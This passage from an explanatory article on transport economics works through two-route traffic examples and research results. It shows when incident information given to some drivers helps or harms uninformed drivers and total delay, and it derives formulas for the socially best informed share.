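The two examples differ only in how the incident changes the slope of route 1's travel time, and this determines whether the uninformed gain or lose. Suppose that travel times are affine (straight-line functions of traffic) and that an incident affects only route 1. Route 2's expected time then depends only on its average traffic. So the uninformed gain when informing others raises average traffic on route 1, because that reduces average traffic on route 2, and they lose when informing others lowers it.

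To see when the average rises, suppose for a moment that it stays the same when m thousand drivers become informed. They still move traffic on route 1 out of the incident state and into the normal state. With s for the normal slope of route 1, S for its slope in the incident state and p for the probability of an incident, this move changes route 1's expected time by

−p(1 − p)(S − s)m.

If an incident makes the slope steeper, route 1 is now the quicker route on average. Uninformed drivers move to it until the two expected times are equal again, which raises its average traffic and shortens the trip on route 2. The result is that each thousand informed drivers cut the uninformed travellers' expected time by

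r × p(1 − p)(S − s) / (s̄ + r) minutes,

where r is the slope of route 2 and s̄ is the average slope of route 1. In the capacity incident this is 2 × 0.16 × 2/3.4, or 0.188. With a fixed delay S equals s, and the formula gives zero.

The informed help others by leaving route 1 when each extra vehicle on it causes the most delay. If an extra vehicle causes the same delay in both states, the average does not depend on when they leave.

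Uninformed travellers can also lose. Suppose an incident closes part of route 1 and diverts its traffic onto a long, empty road, so that the trip takes 30 minutes however many people drive it. The slope falls from 1 to 0, and the uninformed expect 24 + 0.114m minutes. Informed drivers now use route 1 on normal days, when each extra driver slows the others, and avoid it on incident days, when they would not slow anyone there. Such incidents are probably rare, and Liu and colleagues rule them out by assuming that an incident never makes the slope less steep.

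The formula holds only while some uninformed drivers use each route. If the fixed delay were 30 minutes instead of 6, the uninformed would expect 27 minutes at first, and they would all have stopped using route 1 by the time half of all drivers were informed. After that, each further informed driver would take a vehicle off route 2 on normal days, and no uninformed driver would replace it. The expected time of the uninformed would therefore fall, reaching 24.6 minutes when 80 percent of drivers were informed. The average traffic on route 1 would rise over this range, so the underlying rule still holds.

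### A disruption that strikes both routes

Heavy snow does not pick out one road. In the next example there is one unit of traffic, and the two routes take

route 1: g f²

route 2: g(1 − f)² + 1,

where f is the traffic on route 1 and g is 1 in the normal state and 3 in the incident state. The two states are equally likely. Route 2 is longer by one unit of time, and an incident makes congestion three times as bad on both routes at once.

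If nobody is informed, the routes have the same expected time when 2f² = 2(1 − f)² + 1, which gives f = 3/4 and an expected time of 1.125. At that split, route 1 is faster than route 2 in the normal state (0.56 against 1.06) but slower in the incident state (1.69 against 1.19), so informed drivers again take route 1 in the normal state and route 2 after an incident.

Let x be the traffic on route 1 in the normal state and y the traffic in the incident state, so that x = u + m and y = u, with m now a fraction of all traffic. The uninformed are indifferent when

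½x² + ½(3y²) = ½[(1 − x)² + 1] + ½[3(1 − y)² + 1].

Once more the squares cancel, and the condition becomes x + 3y = 3. This gives x = (3 + 3m)/4 and y = (3 − m)/4. Putting these into the two routes' times, the uninformed expect

1.125 + 0.375m²

and the informed expect

0.5 + 0.375(1 + m)².

Uninformed travellers lose as soon as anyone else is informed, and they lose more as the informed share, m, grows. From a share of about 29 percent, informed travellers are also worse off than if no one had the news, though they still do better than the uninformed until the share reaches one third. At m = 1/3, both groups have an expected time of 1.167. If a unit of time is 20 minutes, everyone's expected trip is then 50 seconds longer than if no one had the news.

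The uninformed do not gain here, although average traffic on route 1 rises with m, from 0.75 to 0.83 at the equal-cost share, and by the rule for straight-line times they should. The rule fails because two of its conditions are not met. The incident also affects route 2, so that road's average traffic no longer determines its average time. When others are informed, route 2 has fewer vehicles on average, but it is empty in the normal state, when vehicles would hardly have slowed each other down, and carries a third of all traffic in the incident state, when each vehicle adds three times as much delay.

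That alone would not make the uninformed worse off. If the times on the two routes were g f and g(1 − f) + 1, without the squares, the indifference condition would still be x + 3y = 3, and the expected time on route 1 would be (x + 3y)/2 = 1.5 whatever the informed share. The uninformed lose because of the squares. With them, the expected time on route 1 is (x² + 3y²)/2, which is lowest when x and y are equal, given that x + 3y stays at 3. Informed drivers push x and y apart, and the extra vehicles on route 1 in the normal state slow it by more than having fewer vehicles in the incident state speeds it up.

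The difference in free-flow times also matters, because without it traffic would split evenly in both states and drivers would have no use for the news. Lindsey, Daniel and colleagues (2014), in *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions*, showed for two-route networks that the benefits of information depend on this difference, on the shape of the travel time functions and on how severe congestion is. The snow example has the three features that together lead their model to predict a paradoxical result, according to Rapoport, Gisches and colleagues (2014), who tested it in a companion paper with the same title: unequal free-flow costs, costs that rise ever more steeply with traffic, and capacities on the two routes that rise and fall together.

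### Normal days and incident days

An average can hide large changes in both states. The table gives an uninformed driver's travel time on each route when nobody is informed and at the equal-cost share.

| Example | Route | Normal state | Incident state | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity incident (minutes) | 1 | 22.53 to 23.00 | 29.59 to 26.20 | 23.94 to 23.64 |
| Capacity incident (minutes) | 2 | 23.94 to 23.00 | 23.94 to 26.20 | 23.94 to 23.64 |
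| Fixed delay (minutes) | 1 | 22.60 to 23.00 | 28.60 to 27.00 | 23.80 to 23.80 |
| Fixed delay (minutes) | 2 | 23.80 to 23.00 | 23.80 to 27.00 | 23.80 to 23.80 |
| Shared disruption (time units) | 1 | 0.56 to 1.00 | 1.69 to 1.33 | 1.125 to 1.167 |
| Shared disruption (time units) | 2 | 1.06 to 1.00 | 1.19 to 1.33 | 1.125 to 1.167 |

In all three examples, informed drivers crowd onto route 1 in the normal state, when it is the better route, and slow down the uninformed drivers there. After an incident, they shift to route 2, which reduces congestion on route 1. Uninformed drivers on route 2 therefore have an emptier road on normal days and a more crowded one after an incident. Whether uninformed drivers gain overall depends on the balance of these effects, which differs in each example.

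A survey of uninformed drivers on a normal day would therefore be misleading. On the capacity-incident network, drivers on route 1 would report that the road had become slower since other people got the app, which would be true on about four days in five.

The changes also affect how predictable a trip is. On the same network, the gap between a good day and a bad day on route 1 shrinks from 7.1 minutes to 3.2. Route 2, which used to take 23.94 minutes every day, now varies by 3.2 minutes too. Drivers who care only about the average are all 18 seconds better off, but cautious drivers on route 2 may lose, like the most risk-averse drivers in de Palma and colleagues' model. When every driver in that model is risk-neutral, those who don't buy information gain exactly as much as buyers do after paying the fee.

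### When the informed can stay at home

Uninformed travellers can also benefit where there is no second route. Emmerink, Verhoef and Nijkamp (1995), in *Network Efficiency and Drivers' Behaviour in an ATIS Environment*, modelled a single road and people who decide each day whether to drive on it. Informed people know the state of the road when they decide, while uninformed people know only the average. The cost of driving and the demand for it are both linear.

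When there is no incident, some informed people drive only because they know the road is clear, which raises the cost of driving for everyone. After an incident, some informed people choose not to drive, which lowers the cost. Emmerink and colleagues proved that the decrease is on average at least as large as the increase, so the expected cost falls or stays the same. When it falls, more uninformed people find it worth driving, and those who already drove also gain.

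The proof assumes, as in the two-route case, that an incident makes the cost of driving rise at least as steeply with traffic as it does in the normal state. If the slope were equal in both states, the effects of extra drivers on normal days and fewer drivers on incident days would cancel out, and the uninformed would neither gain nor lose.

Informed people who would drive in either state never act on the news, so, like the uninformed, they can gain only through other people's decisions. Emmerink and colleagues observe that in theory it would be enough to inform only those whose plans the news would change, although they would be hard to identify.

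The gain can also become a loss when people can change how much they travel. De Palma and colleagues describe a 1998 model by Emmerink and others in which drivers dislike unpredictable travel times as well as long ones. If they dislike unpredictability enough, the uninformed can end up worse off, because informed drivers no longer face any uncertainty and so travel more, adding traffic to the roads they share.

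## How can information that each traveller wants raise total delay?

A driver deciding whether to get an incident app compares their own trip with and without it, and doesn't count how their new route choices affect other people. The app can save the driver time but raise total travel time, if the new routes delay others by more than the driver saves. This effect on others resembles the congestion externality of an extra vehicle, except that it can also be a benefit.

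### The effect of one more informed driver

In the capacity-incident example, a crash on one day in five triples the slope of route 1, and m thousand of the 5 thousand drivers are informed. Up to the equal-cost share, a driver who becomes informed saves 1.129 − 0.706m minutes a trip. That driver now takes the same road as the other informed drivers every day, which costs them 0.518m minutes between them. The uninformed save 0.188(5 − m) minutes between them. For each driver who becomes informed, other people therefore save a net

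0.188(5 − m) − 0.518m = 0.941 − 0.706m minutes.

The table shows both effects, in minutes per trip, for one more informed driver at different informed shares.

| Informed drivers (thousand) | Informed share | Saved by the new informed driver | Saved by everyone else | Total saved | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.13 | 0.94 | 2.07 | 23.941 |
| 1.00 | 20% | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 23.668 |
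| 1.33 | 26.7% | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 23.640 |
| 1.47 | 29.3% | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0 | 23.637 |
| 1.60 | 32% | 0 | −0.19 | −0.19 | 23.640 |

The first informed drivers help others almost as much as themselves, because they leave route 1 when it is blocked. The benefit to others shrinks as more informed drivers crowd one another, and once 26.7 percent are informed, each new informed driver harms the rest. The driver's own gain exceeds that harm until the share reaches 29.3 percent, which is the socially best share and gives an average trip of 23.6375 minutes.

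When between 29.3 and 32 percent of drivers have the app, an uninformed driver still saves time by getting it, but the average trip gets longer as more drivers do so. Above 32 percent, the average stays at 23.64 minutes because additional users no longer change the traffic pattern.

Liu and colleagues proved that this can happen more generally on two routes, although the uninformed drivers in their model hold different beliefs. In their model too, the socially best informed share is never above the equal-cost share. When it is lower, there is a range between the two in which uninformed drivers would gain from becoming informed, but drivers as a whole would lose. They note that the best informed share was also below 100 percent in Mahmassani and Jayakrishnan's 1991 simulations.

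Since one traveller's use of incident information can help or harm others, it is not obvious whether a government should encourage or discourage it. Emmerink, Verhoef and colleagues concluded in *Endogenising demand for information in road transport* that either a subsidy or a tax can improve efficiency, depending on the price of the information.

### Why informed drivers switch too much

A planner who knew the state every day and could assign routes would put 3.67 thousand vehicles on route 1 in the normal state and 2.2 thousand after an incident, a difference of 1.47 thousand. When everyone is informed and chooses freely, 4 thousand vehicles take route 1 in the normal state and 2.4 thousand after an incident, a difference of 1.6 thousand. Informed drivers therefore overuse route 1 in both states, and more of them switch between routes than the planner would want.

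The overuse comes from the congestion externality. When travel time rises linearly with traffic, the delay that one more vehicle adds to others on a route equals its own congestion delay there, which is the travel time minus the free-flow time. When the two routes take equally long, the route with the shorter free-flow time has more congestion delay, so an extra vehicle delays others more there. The free-flow time is 19 minutes on route 1 and 21 minutes on route 2. In either state, then, a driver who moves from route 2 to route 1 at equal travel times loses no time but adds a total of 2 minutes to other drivers' travel time.

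The number of vehicles the planner would move off route 1 depends on how steeply travel times rise with traffic. One more vehicle adds a different amount to total time on each route, and moving a thousand vehicles from route 1 to route 2 shrinks that gap by twice the sum of the two slopes. The sum is 3 minutes per thousand vehicles in the normal state and 5 after an incident, so a 2-minute gap means route 1 has about 330 vehicles too many in the normal state and 200 too many after an incident. The difference, about 130 vehicles, is the excess switching.

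The same reasoning explains the 0.19 minutes of harm in the last row of the table. Once the uninformed have adjusted, one more informed driver puts 0.294 more vehicles on route 1 in the normal state and 0.706 fewer after an incident. Each vehicle added to route 1 adds a net 2 minutes to other drivers' total travel time, and each one removed cuts it by 2 minutes. Since normal days are four times as common as incident days, the harm is 2(0.8 × 0.294 − 0.2 × 0.706), or 0.19 minutes. The informed driver gains nothing because both routes already take the same time.

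### A formula for the socially best share

The result extends to any two routes with straight-line travel times, provided that an incident changes only the slope of route 1 and that some uninformed drivers use each route. Let D be total traffic, a₂ the slope of route 2, and d the extra free-flow time on route 2. Let Aₙ be the sum of the two routes' slopes in the normal state and Aₐ the sum in the incident state. If f is the traffic on route 1, then route 1 takes longer than route 2 by

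Af − (a₂D + d) minutes,

where A is the sum of slopes in the current state. When enough drivers are informed, they switch until this difference is zero in both states. Route 1 then carries (a₂D + d)/Aₙ in the normal state and (a₂D + d)/Aₐ after an incident. The equal-cost number of informed drivers is the difference between the two:

equal-cost number: (a₂D + d)(1/Aₙ − 1/Aₐ).

Total travel time in a given state is a constant plus Af² − (2a₂D + d)f. Below the equal-cost share, the number of informed drivers, m, equals the difference in route 1's traffic between the two states. The uninformed are indifferent between the routes when the average of Af over the states equals a₂D + d. Let Ā be the average of Aₙ and Aₐ, weighted by the probability of each state. When one more driver is informed, route 1's traffic must rise by pAₐ/Ā in the normal state and fall by (1 − p)Aₙ/Ā in the incident state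 to keep the uninformed indifferent. The resulting change in expected total time is

[p(1 − p)/Ā] × [2AₙAₐm − (2a₂D + d)(Aₐ − Aₙ)].

This is negative when m is small and positive when it is large. It is zero at

socially best number: (a₂D + d/2)(1/Aₙ − 1/Aₐ).

In the capacity incident, a₂D is 10, d is 2, Aₙ is 3 and Aₐ is 5. The socially best number of informed travellers is 11 × 2/15, or 1.47 thousand, and the equal-cost number is 12 × 2/15, or 1.6 thousand. Neither number depends on the probability of an incident, so rarer incidents make information less valuable without changing how many people should have it.

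The two numbers differ only in how much of d they include, so they are equal when d is zero, that is, when the routes have the same free-flow time. Wu and colleagues assumed equal free-flow times in their two-route example, so there the average trip gets shorter as the share of informed travellers rises to about 27 percent and then stays the same. With equal free-flow times, drivers who know the state also split between the routes as the planner would, so information causes no excess switching.

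A larger free-flow difference d widens the gap, but the formula no longer applies if d is so large that every driver would take route 1 in the normal state. Liu and colleagues assume that d is smaller than this and that, in the normal state, route 2 is at least as steep as route 1. Under these assumptions, the formulas give a socially best number that is more than three quarters of the equal-cost number. Free distribution of information therefore cannot overshoot the best share by much when an incident only reduces the capacity of one route.

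### When informing everyone achieves nothing

The result differs in the fixed-delay example, where the incident adds 6 minutes to route 1 without making its travel time rise faster with traffic. A driver who becomes informed saves 0.96 − 0.48m minutes, the uninformed are unaffected, and the drivers who were already informed lose 0.48m minutes in total. The gain and the harm are equal at m = 1, when 20 percent of drivers are informed and the average trip takes 23.70 minutes. The average then rises as more drivers become informed, reaching 23.8 minutes at the equal-cost share of 40 percent, the same as with nobody informed.

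Each driver who becomes informed while the informed share is between those two levels has a sensible reason to want the information. At 30 percent, for example, an uninformed driver could save 14 seconds a trip by becoming informed, but this would add a total of 43 seconds to the other informed drivers' trips.

Switching wastes more time here than in the capacity incident because the fixed delay changes which route has the shorter free-flow time. On normal days route 1's is shorter by 2 minutes, but after an incident it rises to 25 minutes while route 2's stays at 21. When the travel times are equal, an extra vehicle therefore delays other drivers by 2 minutes more in total on route 1 than on route 2 on a normal day, and by 4 minutes more on route 2 than on route 1 after an incident. On both kinds of day, informed drivers who switch end up on the route where they delay others more. With full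 information, 2 thousand vehicles switch routes when the state changes, whereas the planner would move only 1 thousand.

This result does not depend on the number of minutes or the probability. With a fixed delay, the socially best number of informed drivers is half the equal-cost number, and informing everyone eliminates the whole gain, as long as both routes stay in use.

Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, proved that informing everyone leaves expected total travel time unchanged on a much wider class of networks, provided every route carries some traffic both when nobody is informed and when everybody is. The result holds for any layout of roads, any number of origins and destinations, and random added delays on any road. It assumes that travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic, at a rate the random delays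 do not change.

When drivers are fully informed, the equilibrium shift in traffic is proportional to the added delay. Averaged over all states, each road therefore carries the same traffic as it would if nobody knew the state, and average travel times are also the same.

Ambrogio and colleagues illustrate the result with two parallel roads, each with a slope of 1, and one unit of traffic. One road has a free-flow time of 2, and the other has a free-flow time of 1.8 + x or 1.8 − x, with equal probability. The average trip takes 2.4 both with no information and with full information, whatever the value of x. A planner who knew the state could reduce the average to 2.395 − x²/8, which is 2.315 at the largest value of x they consider, 0.8. The potential gain from using the information well therefore grows as the road becomes more unpredictable, but full information provides none of this gain.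 Informing a fraction x/2 of the drivers, following the rule that half the equal-cost number is best, would reduce the average to 2.4 − x²/8, which is within 0.005 of the planner's figure.

The condition that every route stays in use holds on the two-route network only for added delays of up to 12 minutes. With the earlier 30-minute delay, all drivers who know about an incident avoid route 1, and informing everyone cuts the average trip from 27 minutes to 24.6. The average is lowest, at 24.55 minutes, when 73 percent of drivers are informed, so informing everyone makes the average trip only about 3 seconds longer than that. After a severe blockage there is hardly any choice about how many drivers should switch, so there is little room for too many to switch.

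### When informing everyone lengthens the average trip

In the shared-disruption example, heavy snow triples the congestion on both routes at once on half of all days. If m is now the informed share, a driver who becomes informed saves 0.25 − 0.75m. That driver costs the other informed drivers 0.75m(1 + m) between them and the uninformed 0.75m(1 − m), a total harm of 1.5m. The average travel time is

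1.125 − 0.25m + 1.125m².

Total delay falls from 1.125 when no drivers are informed to 1.111 when one ninth are. It then rises, returning to 1.125 at two ninths and reaching 1.167 at one third, and stays at that level as more drivers are informed.

If a unit of time is 20 minutes, a lone informed driver saves 5 minutes a trip. When two ninths of drivers are informed, the average trip is as long as if nobody had the news, yet an uninformed driver can still save 1 minute 40 seconds by getting it. Between two ninths and one third, drivers still gain by becoming informed, but each one who does makes the average trip even longer than if nobody had the news.

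In this example, total travel time goes up even though every driver correctly anticipates what the others will do. This differs from the case transport researchers have long known about, where information makes traffic worse because drivers overreact to it, as when an alert sends too many of them to the same detour.

A planner would put 67 percent of traffic on route 1 on clear days and 56 percent on snowy days. Uninformed drivers put 75 percent on it in both cases. If all drivers are informed, they put 100 percent on it on clear days and 67 percent on snowy days. Information therefore greatly increases overuse of route 1 on clear days and reduces it on snowy days. The delay from overuse grows with its square, so the delay added on clear days outweighs the delay saved on snowy days, even though the same overuse causes three times as much delay in snow.

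| | Capacity incident (minutes) | Fixed delay (minutes) | Shared disruption (time units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trip, nobody informed | 23.941 | 23.800 | 1.125 |
| Socially best share | 29.3% | 20% | 11.1% |
| Average trip at that share | 23.637 | 23.704 | 1.111 |
| Equal-cost share | 32% | 40% | 33.3% |
| Average trip, everybody informed | 23.640 | 23.800 | 1.167 |
| Average trip, routes assigned by a planner who knows the state | 23.579 | 23.693 | 0.944 |

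In all three examples, informing the socially best share of drivers saves exactly as much time as the same news would save a planner who assigned every driver a route. In the capacity incident, for example, knowing the state would let the planner cut the average trip from 23.882 to 23.579 minutes, a saving of 0.30 minutes. Informing the best share saves the same amount, cutting the average trip from 23.941 to 23.637 minutes. At that share, as many vehicles switch routes as the planner would switch, which leaves route 1 overused by the same amount in both states.

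The size of the harm differs widely among the three examples. In the capacity incident, informing everyone instead of the best share of drivers adds 0.15 seconds to each driver's trip, which nobody would notice, while the information saves 18 seconds. In the fixed-delay example it adds 5.8 seconds a trip, or 8 hours of driving time for every hour of traffic, and cancels the whole benefit of the information. In the shared disruption, informing everyone makes the average trip 5 percent longer than at the best share and 3.7 percent longer than with no information.

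In the snow example, these harms are small next to the delay caused by selfish route choice, since even uninformed drivers spend 19 percent more time on the road than they would under the planner's routing. But the harms are not small next to the possible benefit of information. The best possible use of the news saves 17 seconds on a trip of more than 22 minutes, while giving it to everyone adds 50 seconds.

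### The conditions under which information hurts

The snow example was chosen to produce harm. Lindsey and colleagues analysed two-route networks in general, comparing total travel costs when no driver knows the state of the roads with the costs when all of them do. They allowed free-flow times, capacities or both to vary unpredictably. Information is more likely to raise total costs, they found, when

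- free-flow costs on the two routes differ appreciably,
- travel costs are convex, meaning that they rise ever more steeply with traffic,
- the shocks to the two routes are similar in size, and
- conditions on the two routes are strongly and positively correlated.

In the version of the model that Rapoport and colleagues tested, information raises total expected costs when capacities on the two routes are perfectly correlated, as in the snow example, and lowers them when capacities vary independently.

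Suppose that route 2 is longer by d units of free-flow time instead of 1, and everything else in the snow example stays the same. For d up to 1, informing everyone then raises the average trip time by d²/24, which is 0.042 at d = 1. Halving the difference in free-flow time cuts this increase to a quarter, and the increase is zero when the free-flow times are equal.

If travel times rise linearly with traffic instead of with its square, informing everyone leaves the average travel time unchanged, as in the fixed-delay example. The harm therefore depends on travel times that curve upwards as traffic grows.

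The effect of correlation is the easiest to see. Let each route be disrupted on half of all days, but independently of the other. Without information nothing changes, because drivers compare only the average time on each route, and the average trip still takes 1.125. With information it now takes 1.120, slightly less. The average hides two quite different kinds of day:

| Routes disrupted | Average trip, everybody informed | Share of days if independent | Share of days if perfectly correlated |
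|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 1.167 | 50% | 100% |
| Only one | 1.073 | 50% | 0% |

When only one route is disrupted, informed drivers learn which road has spare capacity, and those who switch to it relieve the disrupted one. When both routes are in the same state, neither gains capacity relative to the other. Drivers still respond to the information, because on a clear day congestion matters less to them and route 1's shorter free-flow time matters more. In this example, information raises total travel time if the correlation between the two routes' states exceeds about 0.11.

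The similarity of the shocks matters for much the same reason. If snow triples congestion on route 1 but leaves route 2 unaffected, the harm from informing everyone falls from 0.042 to about 0.001.

These conditions suggest that an alert about a crash should be safer to broadcast widely than a general warning that traffic is heavy today. A crash usually affects one road, whereas bad weather, a holiday rush or a large public event affects many at once. But the conditions describe tendencies for two routes, and the size of the effect depends on the particular roads.

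De Palma and colleagues found a case where information always helps, at least when drivers care only about their expected travel time. In their model, the risky route is congested only on bad days. They split the effect of informing everyone into three parts. On good days, drivers who would otherwise have taken the safe route save time by switching to the risky one, which Zhang and Verhoef call a decision-making benefit. On bad days, drivers who would otherwise have taken the risky route save time because some of them switch to the safe one. Drivers already on the safe route lose time on those days because others join them.

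In their numerical example with risk-neutral drivers, the three parts, averaged over all 10,000 drivers and all days, come to:

- a saving of 0.96 minutes on good days, when 2,000 drivers cut their trip from 26 minutes to 20;
- a saving of 2.77 minutes on bad days, when the 8,000 who would have spent 50 minutes on the risky route spend 32.7 on one route or the other;
- a loss of 0.27 minutes on bad days, when the 2,000 on the safe route spend 32.7 minutes instead of 26.

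Together they save 3.46 minutes a driver. De Palma and colleagues proved that the good-day saving alone always exceeds the loss. The proof requires the good-day road to have no congestion, so that drivers who move to it slow nobody down. The snow example doesn't meet this condition, because on a clear day the drivers who learn that route 1 is fast make it slower for everyone on it.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

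Lindsey and colleagues assumed that drivers minimise their expected travel time. *Effect of Pre-Trip Information in a Traffic Network with Stochastic Travel Conditions* (2025) extends their two-route model to drivers who also care about variability in travel time. Without information, each driver chooses the route with the lower travel time budget, which is the expected time plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The multiple is positive for cautious drivers, zero for risk-neutral ones and negative for risk-seeking ones. Incidents occur independently on the two routes, and welfare is again measured by total travel time.

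If everybody would take the same route without information, then in this model information never raises total travel time. Uninformed drivers all take one route only when the multiple is below a threshold that depends on the two roads, so drivers who like to gamble are more likely than cautious ones to all take the same road.

Information can also raise total travel time when the routes' capacities vary independently. In one numerical example with free-flow times of 0 and 5 on the two routes, full information raises total travel time once drivers count more than 2.14 standard deviations in their budget. This is probably because caution can correct for the congestion externality. In several of the paper's cases, total travel time without information falls as drivers become more cautious, up to a point, because they avoid a route that risk-neutral drivers would overuse. Information removes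 the uncertainty that made them avoid it. When the free-flow times were equal, information lowered total travel time at every level of risk aversion, although drivers on one of the two routes could still lose.

The comparison measures welfare only in minutes, although cautious drivers in the model would accept a longer trip for a more predictable one. A driver who spends slightly longer on the road but knows in advance how long the trip will take may well prefer that, so the example shows that delay rises but not necessarily that drivers are worse off.

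In *The benefit of ignorance for traffic through a random congestible network*, Saray, Pozderac and colleagues (2025) made every driver equally unsure, rather than varying how many drivers are informed. They began with the pair of roads described earlier, one that always takes an hour and one that takes an hour multiplied by the fraction of drivers on it. Drivers who can tell the roads apart all take the second, and the average trip takes an hour. If they cannot, they split evenly and the average falls to 45 minutes, the lowest possible. If drivers are only partly unsure, putting a weight of 10 percent on each road being of the other type, one in ten takes the fixed one-hour road and the average is 54.6 minutes.

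Saray and colleagues then mixed the two types of road at random in a large grid, with traffic crossing from one side to the other. They measured ignorance on a scale from 0, where drivers know each road's type, to 1, where they cannot tell the types apart. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, any level of ignorance up to two thirds shortened the average trip, whatever the mix of roads. The largest improvement, about 5 percent, came when roughly 64 percent of roads were of the fast type, the point at which unbroken chains of fast roads begin to cross a large grid. On larger grids the improvement shrank to almost nothing except near that point, and complete ignorance could make trips far longer.

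The value of two thirds can be checked by hand. If a fraction x of all traffic uses a fast road, the road takes time x to travel. An extra driver spends x on it and adds another x to the trips of others, so total travel time rises by 2x. A driver with an ignorance level of two thirds gives a weight of two thirds to the true time, x, and one third to the slow road's time, 1, and so perceives (1 + 2x)/3. Apart from a constant, this is a third of the total time the driver adds. The constant doesn't affect route choice because every route across the grid uses the same number of roads. On the same scale, slow roads look worse to drivers than the total time they add there, by x/3, but few drivers use them. At this level of ignorance, drivers therefore choose routes almost as if they took into account the delay they cause others.

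This strong result applies to a stylised network. The roads are fixed and have no incidents, and every driver is equally uncertain. Drivers also don't form beliefs by Bayes' rule, since the weight they give to the wrong type does not depend on how common each type is. The largest improvement, 5 percent at one particular mix of roads, is similar in size to the harm from full information in the snow example.

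All of these models leave out the time traffic takes to respond to news. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (2026) models parallel routes on which drivers shift gradually in response to announced travel times, while traffic density changes at the same pace. It derives conditions on the announcements under which traffic that starts out flowing freely always stays that way. These announcements can differ from the true travel times, and the paper uses the size of the difference to measure how credible drivers would find them.

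## Does it matter what uninformed travellers assume about informed ones?

The results so far assume that uninformed drivers don't know whether route 1 has an incident today, but do know that informed drivers leave it on the days when a crash slows it. Real drivers may not take this into account. Liu and colleagues assumed that they don't, and for the same roads and incidents they found an equal-cost share of 80 percent instead of 32 percent.

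### A mistaken belief about other people's messages

In their model, uninformed drivers know how often incidents happen and how often informed drivers receive each message, but they treat the two as unrelated. The capacity incident, for example, happens on 20 percent of days, and an app that is always right sends alerts on exactly those days. Uninformed drivers know both frequencies but not that the days are the same. They therefore think that an alert coincides with an incident on only 4 percent of days, that the app misses an incident on 16 percent, and that it raises a false alarm on another 16 percent.

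Liu and colleagues also describe the alternative, in which everybody knows how accurate each service is. They think this assumption might suit firms that have researched their competitors' services, but that ordinary commuters are more likely to know only how often others receive each message. Informed drivers make no mistake in this model, since the uninformed drive the same way every day.

Uninformed drivers expect route 1 to take 19 minutes plus 1.4 minutes for every thousand vehicles it carries on average. It takes less than that on average, because informed drivers avoid it when each extra vehicle causes three times the usual delay. For every thousand drivers who switch routes depending on the news, the uninformed overestimate route 1's expected time by 0.2 × 0.8 × (3 − 1) = 0.32 minutes. They estimate route 2's expected time correctly, because it depends only on that route's average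 traffic.

The mistake does no harm if an incident adds a fixed number of minutes, because each vehicle causes the same delay with or without an incident. In the fixed-delay example, the equal-cost share is 40 percent under either belief.

### The four regimes

The model has three kinds of driver: uninformed, informed with an alert, and informed without one. Each kind can use only route 1, only route 2, or both, which makes 27 possible patterns. Liu and colleagues found that only four of these patterns occur in equilibrium, and that which one occurs depends on the share of drivers who are informed.

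When informed drivers make up no more than 28 percent of the total, or 1.41 thousand drivers, they all take route 1 on normal days and all avoid it after an incident. Uninformed drivers use both routes. Their choices keep route 1's average traffic at 3.53 thousand, the same as when nobody is informed, because at that level they think the two routes are equally fast.

When 28 percent of drivers are informed, route 1 carries only 2.4 thousand vehicles after an incident and both routes then take 26.2 minutes, so informed drivers start to use both on those days. From there to 76 percent, traffic doesn't change. Route 1 still carries 3.81 thousand vehicles on normal days and 2.4 thousand after an incident, but different drivers use it. If a driver on route 2 gets the app and moves to route 1 on normal days, an uninformed driver who expects route 1 to be too busy moves to route 2.

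When the informed share of drivers reaches 76 percent, no uninformed drivers are left on route 1. Each additional informed driver then adds to route 1's normal-day traffic without displacing anyone, until that traffic reaches 4 thousand at a share of 80 percent. Above 80 percent, informed drivers use both routes in both states, the routes take equally long in each state, and traffic is the same as if everyone knew the state.

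| Informed share | Expected time of the informed (minutes) | Expected time of the uninformed (minutes) | Relative value (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0% | 22.81 | 23.94 | 1.13 | 23.94 |
| 28% | 23.49 | 23.64 | 0.15 | 23.60 |
| 50% | 23.49 | 23.70 | 0.21 | 23.60 |
| 76% | 23.49 | 23.94 | 0.45 | 23.60 |
| 80% and above | 23.64 | 23.64 | 0 | 23.64 |

Their first theorem states that the relative value of information is positive while the informed share is below the last boundary, 80 percent in this example, and zero from there on. The proof goes state by state. If all the informed drivers take the same route in some state, it is the faster one, and some uninformed drivers must be on the slower one. If the informed use both routes, the two take equally long and the informed have no advantage in that state. In this example, the informed all take route 1 on normal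 days until their share reaches 80 percent.

The second theorem covers the social value. It rises up to the first boundary, stays flat up to the second, and is constant again above the third. Between 76 and 80 percent it can rise, fall, or do one and then the other, depending on how route 1's normal-day traffic compares with the 3.67 thousand that a planner would choose. Here route 1 already has 3.81 thousand vehicles when that range begins, so adding more only lengthens the average trip. By the corollary to the theorem, the socially best share is therefore 28 percent, the smallest one that gives the lowest average. Liu (2015), in *On the effect and value of information in Bayesian routing games*, had already reported both thresholds, one for private and one for social value. (The 2016 paper's printed cost formula for the range between 76 and 80 percent has the normal-state slope where the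 incident-state slope belongs, but this doesn't affect the theorem.)

When between 28 and 80 percent of drivers are informed, the uninformed ones would on average gain from having the app, yet informing more of them never shortens the average trip. That range is very wide, but informing too many drivers lengthens the average trip only slightly, by 2.6 seconds if everyone is informed instead of 28 percent.

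The socially best share would also jump from about 25 percent to 73 percent if incidents happened on more than about 39 percent of days. Route 1 would then have fewer normal-day vehicles than the planner wants when the share reached the 76-percent boundary, which would by then be nearer 73. This too has little effect on the average trip, which is only 0.2 seconds shorter at the best share than at 23 percent when incidents happen on 60 percent of days.

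### Why the relative value rises in the middle

Liu and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that the relative value triples from 0.15 to 0.45 minutes as the share of informed travellers rises from 28 to 76 percent. This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' theorem that a service's relative value never rises as its users become more numerous, because the theorem requires every group's beliefs to come from the same set of probabilities. Here they can't, because the informed are certain that alerts and incidents coincide, while the uninformed think they seldom do.

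The rise comes entirely from a change in who is left without the app. In this range, an uninformed driver on route 1 takes exactly as long as an informed one, and an uninformed driver on route 2 takes 0.45 minutes longer. As the informed share grows, uninformed drivers disappear from route 1 but remain on route 2, so their average travel time rises although neither road has changed. For a driver who stays on one road, the gain from getting the app never rises as others get it.

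### What happens if the uninformed have it right

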